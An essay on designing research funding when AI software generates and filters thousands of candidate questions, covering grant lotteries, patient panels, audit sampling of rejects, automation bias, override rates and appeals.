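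Since 2022, the British Academy, Britain's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applicants who pass a quality check. About 60% of applicants pass. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 per round to more than 1,100. Assessors no longer need to rank the applications that pass, but they have nearly twice as many applications to check.

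The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so the gap stayed at two percentage points. A fair draw gives everyone in it the same chance, so any remaining gap must come from the quality check or luck. The lottery seems to have helped mainly by encouraging more people to apply.

This design still requires someone to read every application. A German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching avoids that by drawing lots first. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2024 round. Applicants sent in 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters, of which 5,792 were eligible. The foundation drew 500 and invited full proposals from those applicants. It received 461 proposals, had 229 reviewers assess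 them, and funded 152.

An outline took applicants and their collaborators about 11 hours, and a full proposal about 72. The researchers estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who was willing had written a full proposal. These estimates rely on self-reported hours and plans, but moderate errors would not erase such a large saving.

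The drawback is that the foundation dropped 91% of the eligible ideas without anyone judging them. Applicants split almost evenly on whether they preferred this to ordinary review, and only about a quarter thought it was better for the quality of the funded proposals. Women's share of awards rose from 38% to 47%, but the earlier system was first come, first served, so the comparison can't show that a lottery treats women better than ordinary peer review does.

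Drawing lots first would be a poor way to handle AI proposals unless the funder also limited entries. At the German foundation, a single entry had a 9% chance of being drawn. At those odds, someone who submitted 40 AI-written entries would have a 97% chance of having at least one drawn. A limit of six entries per person would cut that to 42%.

Some funders use lotteries more sparingly. The Swiss foundation draws lots only when applications are on the borderline for funding and reviewers can't separate them. According to Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress*, drawing lots had decided 4.5% of its project applications. Applicants who lose a draw are exempt from the one-proposal limit, which is sensible because nobody had judged their work to be worse.

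A lottery also lets a funder measure what its money achieves. Ordinary grant decisions make this hard because winners and losers differ from the start. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery in 2013, and *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, compared winners with losers as in a medical trial, although it included only 88 researchers.

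Some people will dislike leaving research to chance. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* takes seriously the concern that relying less on peer review could damage public trust. A funder can reduce that risk by explaining that people set the threshold and that the draw only chooses among candidates above it. A hidden ranking based on meaningless differences in score would be as arbitrary as a draw and much harder to challenge.

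### Running more panels, or one panel more often

The ERC already runs 91 panels, each of which meets twice a year, first to shortlist applications and then to interview applicants and decide the final ranking. In *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, Leptin (2026) says the system worked well when each panel had 50 to 150 proposals, but some now have more than 250. Adding members helps only up to a point, because a panel that is too large stops working as a group.

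These are panels of scientists. Citizens' panels would need more time for learning, and they could not cover a list of 10,000 either. Ten panels that each discussed 26 candidates in a day would get through 260. Their results would also be hard to combine, since each panel would have seen different candidates. If every list included the same four candidates, organisers could see whether one panel was stricter than another, but the total would fall to 224.

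It makes more sense to give several panels the same task. Suppose two panels, each chosen by lot from volunteers, set the weights separately. If one gives feasibility 0.70 and the other gives it 0.45, they disagree about A and B, and the funder knows that its priorities depend on who was chosen for the panel. The two panels can then meet and explain their reasons. If they had chosen 0.65 and 0.70, they would have little to discuss.

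A standing panel keeps the same members and meets often. With one workshop a month, it could discuss 312 candidates a year. Its members would learn the subject, remember why they rejected earlier candidates, and be available when a decision can't wait for the next annual round. After a few years, though, they might start to think like the funder's staff. Replacing a third of them each year would limit that, and paying them would let people stay even if they can't afford to lose a day's pay every month.

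### Letting software explore and asking people before committing

A funder can let software read, simulate and compare as many candidates as its computing budget allows, and require human approval for larger commitments. The approval rule should list those commitments, such as grants above a certain size, time on a scarce instrument, research on people or animals, and the use of irreplaceable samples.

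DeBardeleben notes that in Google's trials of Co-Scientist, experts chose which hypotheses received laboratory time. This saves experts from reading every proposal, but they don't know what the software dropped. DeBardeleben recommends that automated laboratories keep records of rejected proposals and failed experiments, which would stop later systems from repeating the work and let people inspect what was rejected.

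People at this second stage have to weigh conflicting aims. The experiment that would teach scientists the most may not be the most urgent. DeBardeleben points out that a rare event with severe consequences may deserve attention even if research on it would yield little new information. A single score doesn't show how the aims were weighed, so the software should show the people approving a project how it rates on each aim.

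Whoever pays for the experiments also influences which questions get tested. Google DeepMind has built a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and the company gives some independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money to test hypotheses that AI agents helped produce. This gets more ideas tested, but if much of the money for testing came with one company's system, questions that system rarely proposed would be less likely to be tested. Google DeepMind also suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space to people with computational hypotheses, which would give researchers more freedom to choose their tools.

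DeBardeleben would also reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of the programme. This can reduce the programme's chance of success only slightly. Suppose a charity has money for ten projects on scarring, and all ten assume that the same type of cell causes it. The assumption has a 70% chance of being right. If it is right, each project has an independent 30% chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. The chance of at least one success is 68.0%. If the charity replaced one project with a test of the assumption, the chance that at least one of the other nine would succeed is 67.2%.

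If the charity funds nine of the projects and uses the tenth grant to test the assumption, the chance of a success among the nine is 67.2%, less than one percentage point lower than if it funded all ten. If it runs the test first and the assumption is wrong, it can spend the other nine grants on something else. A single experiment may not show whether the assumption is right, and waiting for the result takes time. DeBardeleben doesn't say how much capacity to reserve, but one grant in ten seems a reasonable start.

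Software can list the assumptions that the shortlisted projects share, but specialists outside the programme should check the list, because a model that proposed the projects may rely on the same assumptions and leave them out.

### Making a named person answerable for each question

A funder could put Heidari and Mohseni's idea of a named person for each question into practice by paying for a project only after that person has signed a one-page statement. In it, they would state the question, whom the answer would help, which alternatives they considered, and what result would make them stop. DeBardeleben points out that letting an AI agent run the experiment would not transfer the responsibility to the agent.

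The number of projects each person is responsible for has to stay small. A director whose name appears on 400 statements has almost certainly not read them. If it takes five hours to understand a proposal and its alternatives, someone with one 40-hour week can take responsibility for eight.

The statement can include an AI-use plan, much like the data management plans that many funders already require. The plan would list the AI systems and versions used, the main prompts, the number of candidates the systems generated and rejected, and the decisions people made. With a plan from the scientist who submitted six ideas out of 60, the funder would at least know that the other 54 existed.

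A funder that wants to know where its research questions come from should ask applicants to disclose their use of AI and penalise only false statements. Under the NIH rules, an applicant who admits that AI substantially developed a section loses the chance of funding, so a scientist who used AI heavily has a strong reason not to disclose it. If NIH detects the AI use after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, suspend the grant or end it.

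A company can replace its commercial model halfway through a funding round. If a public body governed the model and its updates, it could keep one version fixed for the whole round, publish how it trained and tested the model, and let patients object to changes. Google DeepMind argues for giving all scientists access to the best AI agents, partly so that they can evaluate the agents independently, but access alone would not give scientists or patients control over updates.

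A public model would be expensive, but a small charity could get some of the same benefits by downloading an open model and keeping it unchanged. If every funder used the same public model, they would all miss the same questions, so governments would do better to support several.

### One design for 10,000 candidates a year

Suppose the liver charity receives 10,000 distinct candidates a year and can pay for 12 projects. It accepts up to six short outlines from each applicant and asks for full plans only near the end. The hours below are estimates that assume 300 outlines pass the human quality check.

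| Stage | Candidates remaining | Who does the work | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set themes, criteria and weights, then revise them | 10,000 | Two panels of 15 meet separately for two six-hour days, then together for three hours | 450 |
| Score the outlines | 1,000 | Software picks 800 and staff add 200 at random from the rest | 80 |
| Check quality | 300 | Two readers spend five minutes each on every outline | 167 |
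| Draw lots and fill reserved places | 48 | A draw picks 44, and three specialists spend a day choosing four that could overturn a shared assumption | 24 |
| Discuss | 20 | Each panel reads for four hours and holds a six-hour workshop | 300 |
| Write full plans | 20 | Research teams spend 72 hours on each | 1,440 |
| Review the plans | 20 | Three experts spend 1.9 hours each on every plan | 113 |
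| Choose what to fund | 12 | Ten panel members and five specialists meet for six hours | 90 |
| Organise all of this | | Staff spend 100 working days | 750 |

The total is about 3,400 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for two people. Discussing all 10,000 candidates in workshops of 15 people would take about 35,000 hours, before anyone had written a plan. Full plans for all of them would take 720,000 hours. The figures for writing and reviewing come from the German lottery, and plans for medical research could well take longer.

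The panels' theme shares apply at every cut. Of the 800 outlines that software picks, 320 concern late diagnosis, 280 concern scarring and 200 concern itching. The draw then takes 18, 15 and 11 outlines on those themes, respectively. The 200 outlines that staff add at random go to the readers unmarked, so a reader can't tell which ones the software rejected. Any of these that pass the quality check also enter the draw.

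Each panel discusses 26 outlines, made up of 22 of the 44 from the draw and all four reserved ones. The shared four also show whether one panel is stricter than the other. The charity keeps one of its 12 grants for whichever of the four the panels like best. AI proposals without an applicant need a research team willing to take them on, and no project gets money until a named person has signed for it.

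A smaller charity could run a reduced version. One panel of 15 could spend two days on the weights (180 hours). Two readers could check the software's top 200 outlines and another 100 at random (50 hours). After a draw, the panel could read and discuss 26 outlines (150 hours). The total is 380 hours, not counting the organising or the full plans. Patients would still set the direction, but the charity couldn't compare the results of two panels.

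### What this design still delegates

Nobody reads 9,000 of the 10,000 outlines. The panels set the criteria, but software determines how they apply to each outline, which outlines are duplicates, and which theme each one belongs to. A proposal for a clinic that treats itching in people with late-diagnosed cirrhosis could fit either of two themes, and its chances may depend on which one the software assigns it to.

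If the software's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.35, the best that Bao and colleagues found for general-purpose models, only about 32 of the experts' top 100 candidates would reach the readers, leaving aside the theme shares. At a correlation of 0.7, about 74 would. A charity that can afford to improve only one stage should therefore probably improve the scoring, for example by training the software on judgments from the charity's own panels.

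The draw loses more. If all 32 passed the quality check, about five would reach a workshop. Drawing 44 outlines at random from the full list would include, on average, fewer than one of the top 100, so the design is still about ten times better than chance. The charity could improve the odds by giving two tickets to outlines that both readers rated highly, but unusual ideas would then have a smaller chance.

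Staff also keep some influence. They choose the readers, recruit the teams that turn outlines into plans, and write the first list of criteria that the panels see. The AI systems that produce the outlines influence every later step, because a panel can't choose a question that nobody proposed. Theme shares correct for this only when someone on the panel thinks of the missing theme.

The charity's board would delegate openly by voting on the whole arrangement and publishing the admission rule for each stage. Whoever can suspend the software partway through a round also needs a fallback ready. The simplest is to draw 1,000 outlines at random within the panels' themes and send them to the readers, which would take no more of their time than the ordinary process.

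## Checking that people are still deciding

A charity that publishes its admission rules has told patients how people and software are supposed to share the work. Someone outside the process then has to check whether the work is actually shared that way. The board should agree before the check which results would count as failures, because almost any result can look acceptable once the charity has announced its ten priorities.

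### Reading a random sample of the rejects

The reviewer should start with the rejected research directions, because people look at them least. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examined employers that use software to score job applicants. Most believed the software only supported their managers' decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants. In its case study, a manager reads the applications marked green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them.

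An audit sample is a random selection of rejects that people read to see what the filter is discarding. Suppose software has rejected 10,000 candidates, people read 300 of them, and none deserved a place on the shortlist. The filter may still have made mistakes. If 1% of all the rejects had deserved a place, a random 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as 1%, or 100 candidates. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three:

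**Highest plausible rate when the sample contains no mistakes = 3 ÷ number of rejects read**

If the shortlist has 50 places, the filter could have dropped 100 deserving candidates, twice the number the panel saw, and still passed this audit. To lower that limit to ten, people would have to read 3,000 rejects. With two readers spending five minutes each on every reject, that would take 500 hours instead of 50.

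If the readers find three deserving candidates among the 300, the best estimate is again 100 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 290.

The liver charity's design already includes an audit in which staff send the readers 200 of the 9,200 outlines that the software rejected. Even if none of the 200 passes the quality check, up to 1.5% of all the rejected outlines, or 138, might pass it.

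An audit can also miss a problem in a small theme. If 5% of the rejected proposals concern itching, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Even if none of those 15 is good, up to 18% of all the rejected itching proposals might be good. Staff should therefore sample more rejected proposals from small themes and report each theme separately.

They should also separate human-written proposals from AI-written ones. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a 2026 comparison of research proposals, found that human reviewers gave both kinds similar scores, about 3.5 on average. Two AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals about a point higher than the human-written ones. There were only four human reviewers, and they often disagreed. Still, a filter with the AI reviewers' preference would reject too many of the questions that patients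 and scientists write themselves.

Patients, carers and clinicians should judge the sample, and nobody who chose the filter or its settings should take part. According to the ICO's *Human review*, reviewers also need a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. Some reviewers should be sceptical of AI. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Sceptics caught errors more reliably than people who favoured automation, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

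The judges in an audit should not see the AI's scores, because the scores could sway them and make the filter look better than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in quotes from community conversations. Those who saw a model's suggestions adopted many of them. When the researchers graded the model against those people's labels, its performance appeared to improve.

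Staff can make the audit more informative by mixing in some unmarked shortlisted candidates. The filter is sorting well if the judges would accept 30% of the shortlisted candidates and 2% of the rejects, but it is little better than random selection if they would accept 30% and 25%. At least two people should judge each candidate, because reviewers differ so much. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites a reanalysis of an experiment at a 2014 machine learning conference, which attributed half the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjectivity.

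### Rerunning the filter with one thing changed

The reviewer next runs the swap test, which compares the effect of changing the software with the effect of changing the panel. In practice, it has four steps:

1. Save the longlist, the prompt, the weights and the exact version of the model.
2. Rerun the unchanged filter several times, and count how many of the panel's ten priorities are missing from each new shortlist.
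3. Change the model, the prompt or the weights, one at a time, and count again.
4. If a change removes clearly more priorities than the unchanged reruns did, give the old shortlist to one new panel and the new shortlist to another, and compare their final tens with the original.

The first three steps need no meetings, and they give the minimum number of priorities that would change, because no panel can choose a candidate it never sees. The fourth step needs new panels because the original members would remember their choices. Suppose a new panel given the old shortlist replaces three of the ten priorities, and another given the new shortlist replaces seven. The software probably accounts for about four of those seven changes, though a funder would need more than two panels to be confident of that.

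The result would be bad if rerunning the unchanged filter lost one priority each time but switching to a different model lost six. If all six concerned itching, the charity would also know that its support for itching research depended on its choice of model.

A reviewer who changes the weights should stay within the range the panel would accept. In the earlier example, the panel's choices between pairs of candidates implied a feasibility weight between 0.40 and 0.57, so the reviewer can run the filter at both ends of that range. If a priority passes the filter at 0.40 but not at 0.57, its place depends on an exact weight that the panel never settled.

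The reviewer can also reword the candidates. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes software that cosmetically rewrote papers for about $0.25 each, raising their scores from AI reviewers without improving the science. A charity could polish the prose of 50 rejected outlines without changing their ideas. If many of them then reached the shortlist, the filter would be favoring polished writing and putting patients who write plainly at a disadvantage.

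A filter can pass the model-swap test and still differ from human judgment. In the same work, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores.

### Hiding the AI's ranking from one panel

Even when a shortlist is good, the AI's ranking of it can sway the panel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Anchoring is the related tendency to give too much weight to the first figure or suggestion one sees. Organisers can test for both by giving two panels the same candidates, one with the AI's ranking and the other in shuffled order without scores.

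*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in which 228 people screened 48 entries in a health equity competition. GPT-4 had recommended passing or failing each entry. People who could not see its recommendations made the same decision as GPT-4 54% of the time. The figure was 73% for people who saw the recommendations and 75% for those who also saw GPT-4's reasons.

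GPT-4's recommendations had a large effect on judgments about subjective criteria. When it failed an entry on these criteria, 24% of the people working without its advice also failed the entry, compared with about 44% of those who saw the recommendation and about 56% of those who also saw its reasons. Experts were no less likely than non-experts to follow its advice. The entries had no correct verdicts, so some people may have been right to change their minds. A panel with more than the experiment's two and a half minutes per entry might also resist more. But the result is still worrying for a funder, because judgments of significance are also partly subjective.

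MIT Solve, which runs the competition, received more than 2,900 applications in 2025 and says its AI tool halved screening time. It also warns that persuasive explanations may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential.

Medical experiments can show whether people follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone went wrong after seeing a mistaken AI estimate. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so we can't tell whether some of those experts would have changed their answers on a second look anyway. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its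 influence grew under time pressure.

Training may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. Those with access to unaltered ChatGPT advice averaged 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

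An earlier experiment, from 2023, found a much larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists correctly rated 82.3% of mammograms when a supposed AI system was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

People do not always defer to AI. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants who labelled material before seeing an AI's labels changed only about 16% of their own labels. In the trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who had not.

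Panel members should therefore rank the candidates themselves before seeing any AI ranking. This may not remove the influence, since Rosbach's experts had also made their own estimates first, but it lets organisers measure it:

**Weight of advice = (final rank − first rank) ÷ (AI's rank − first rank)**

If a patient ranks a question 20th, sees that the AI ranked it fourth and moves it to 12th, the weight is 0.5 because the patient has moved halfway towards the AI's ranking. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that found people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Some movement is sensible if the advice contains something new, but if most members had weights close to 1, the panel would be copying the AI.

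To compare whole panels, organisers can count how many of each panel's ten choices are in the AI's top ten. With 26 candidates, a panel choosing at random would pick about four of these. If the panel without the AI ranking picks five and the panel with it picks nine, the ranking probably determined many of the second panel's choices, though the panels may also have different tastes. To allow for this, organisers can show each panel the AI's scores for a different half of the candidates, then check whether both panels follow the AI more closely on the half with scores.

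Members of the panel without the ranking might consult a chatbot anyway. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied a large machine learning conference that randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a rule that allowed limited help. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI. The choice of rule made almost no difference to which papers the conference accepted. This is only modestly reassuring, because neither rule let reviewers ask AI to judge a paper, and the rule-breaking could have hidden some of the effect. A charity can have its panel do the ranking in the room and ask members anonymously afterwards whether they used AI.

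### Working out what the override rate means

The override rate is the share of the software's recommendations that people reverse. A low rate may mean that the filter is good or that people are approving whatever it recommends. The reviewer can learn more if readers record their own choice before seeing the recommendation, as workers did in the experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025). Suppose two readers each judge 100 candidates:

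| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the software before seeing its recommendation | 6 | 30 |
| Switched to the software's view | 0 | 24 |
| Final override rate | 6% | 6% |

Reader A and Reader B would look equally independent if judged only by their override rates. Reader A agreed with the software on almost everything and kept to every independent judgment, while Reader B gave up four out of five disagreements with the software.

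The reviewer can also plant weak candidates among the software's recommendations, such as a question that a recent systematic review has already answered or a trial that needs more patients than the country has. The ICO suggests a similar exercise, which it calls "mystery shopping", to check that human review is meaningful.

Some readers should judge the planted candidates without seeing any recommendation, because people miss flaws without AI too. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. If readers working alone reject 17 of 20 planted candidates, and readers who see the software's approval reject only six, the second group is rubber-stamping. If both groups reject 17 and override few real recommendations, the low override rate probably means the filter is good.

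The reviewer should plant strong candidates among the software's rejections as well. Otherwise, someone who distrusts everything the software recommends will look vigilant. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment that gave students four sound and four flawed AI suggestions, so a student who accepted all eight or rejected all eight would get half right.

A planted candidate has to be one that nearly everyone would judge the same way, so it can test whether panel members are paying attention but not whose values prevail. Organisers should tell the panel in advance that some candidates will be planted, and remove these before the final vote so that they don't take the place of real ones.

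Paperwork can also lower the override rate. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when flagging one meant extra work, and performance bonuses did not reliably help. The ICO advises organisations to record the reason for every override, which makes overrides traceable. But if approving takes one click and overriding takes a paragraph, tired readers will approve more. A charity should ask for a sentence of explanation for both approvals and overrides.

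A check on whether people are still deciding should not set a target for how often they override the AI's recommendations. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to hire worse employees. A reviewer who has to reverse 10% of recommendations can also meet that target by picking them at random.

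### Tracing a rejection and reopening it

For the last check, the reviewer picks 20 rejected candidates at random and tries to find out what happened to each. Staff should be able to produce the candidate's original wording, any broader question it was merged into, its theme, its scores and the cutoff it missed, and to name the model version and the person responsible for the cutoff. If even one of the 20 is untraceable, there may be hundreds more like it among 10,000 rejects.

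Priority setting partnerships already keep records like these, and some also use them for other purposes. According to the James Lind Alliance, the dementia partnership removed questions that research had already answered and passed them to the Alzheimer's Society's communications team, because the questions showed that people had not heard the answers.

A language model's explanation of its recommendation is not enough because, as Lane and colleagues point out, it is plausible text that does not reveal how the model reached that recommendation. The reviewer can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. For example, if a study of homeless people with cirrhosis was rejected and the stated reason is that no data exist, staff can add a suitable dataset to the outline and rerun the filter. If the score barely changes, the missing data were probably not the reason.

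Patients gain little from being able to trace a rejection if they can't challenge it. British data protection law requires safeguards when software alone makes a significant decision about a person. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), covers telling people about the decision, letting them make representations, providing human intervention and letting them contest the outcome. An AI-generated question about itching has no applicant to use those rights, so a charity should let any affected patient group appeal its rejection.

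A group should be able to challenge a single rejection or the rule behind it. If a group shows that the software scored every proposal about rural patients too low, the charity should rescore all of them, including those nobody appealed. People who did not set the filter should hear the appeal. Groups should also be able to challenge decisions in which people overruled the software, since Heidari and Mohseni want people to do this openly so that others can contest it.

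The charity must also be able to act on a successful appeal. It could publish the rejected questions in a searchable list, allow six weeks for appeals and hold back one of its 12 grants until the appeals are over. Well-organised groups will probably appeal more often than isolated patients, so the charity still needs the audit sample to find mistakes that nobody reports.

A lack of appeals may mean that patients are satisfied, or that they don't know they can appeal. The reviewer can ask a patient group to submit a test appeal about a rejected question and check whether it reaches someone who can restore the question before the charity commits its last grant.
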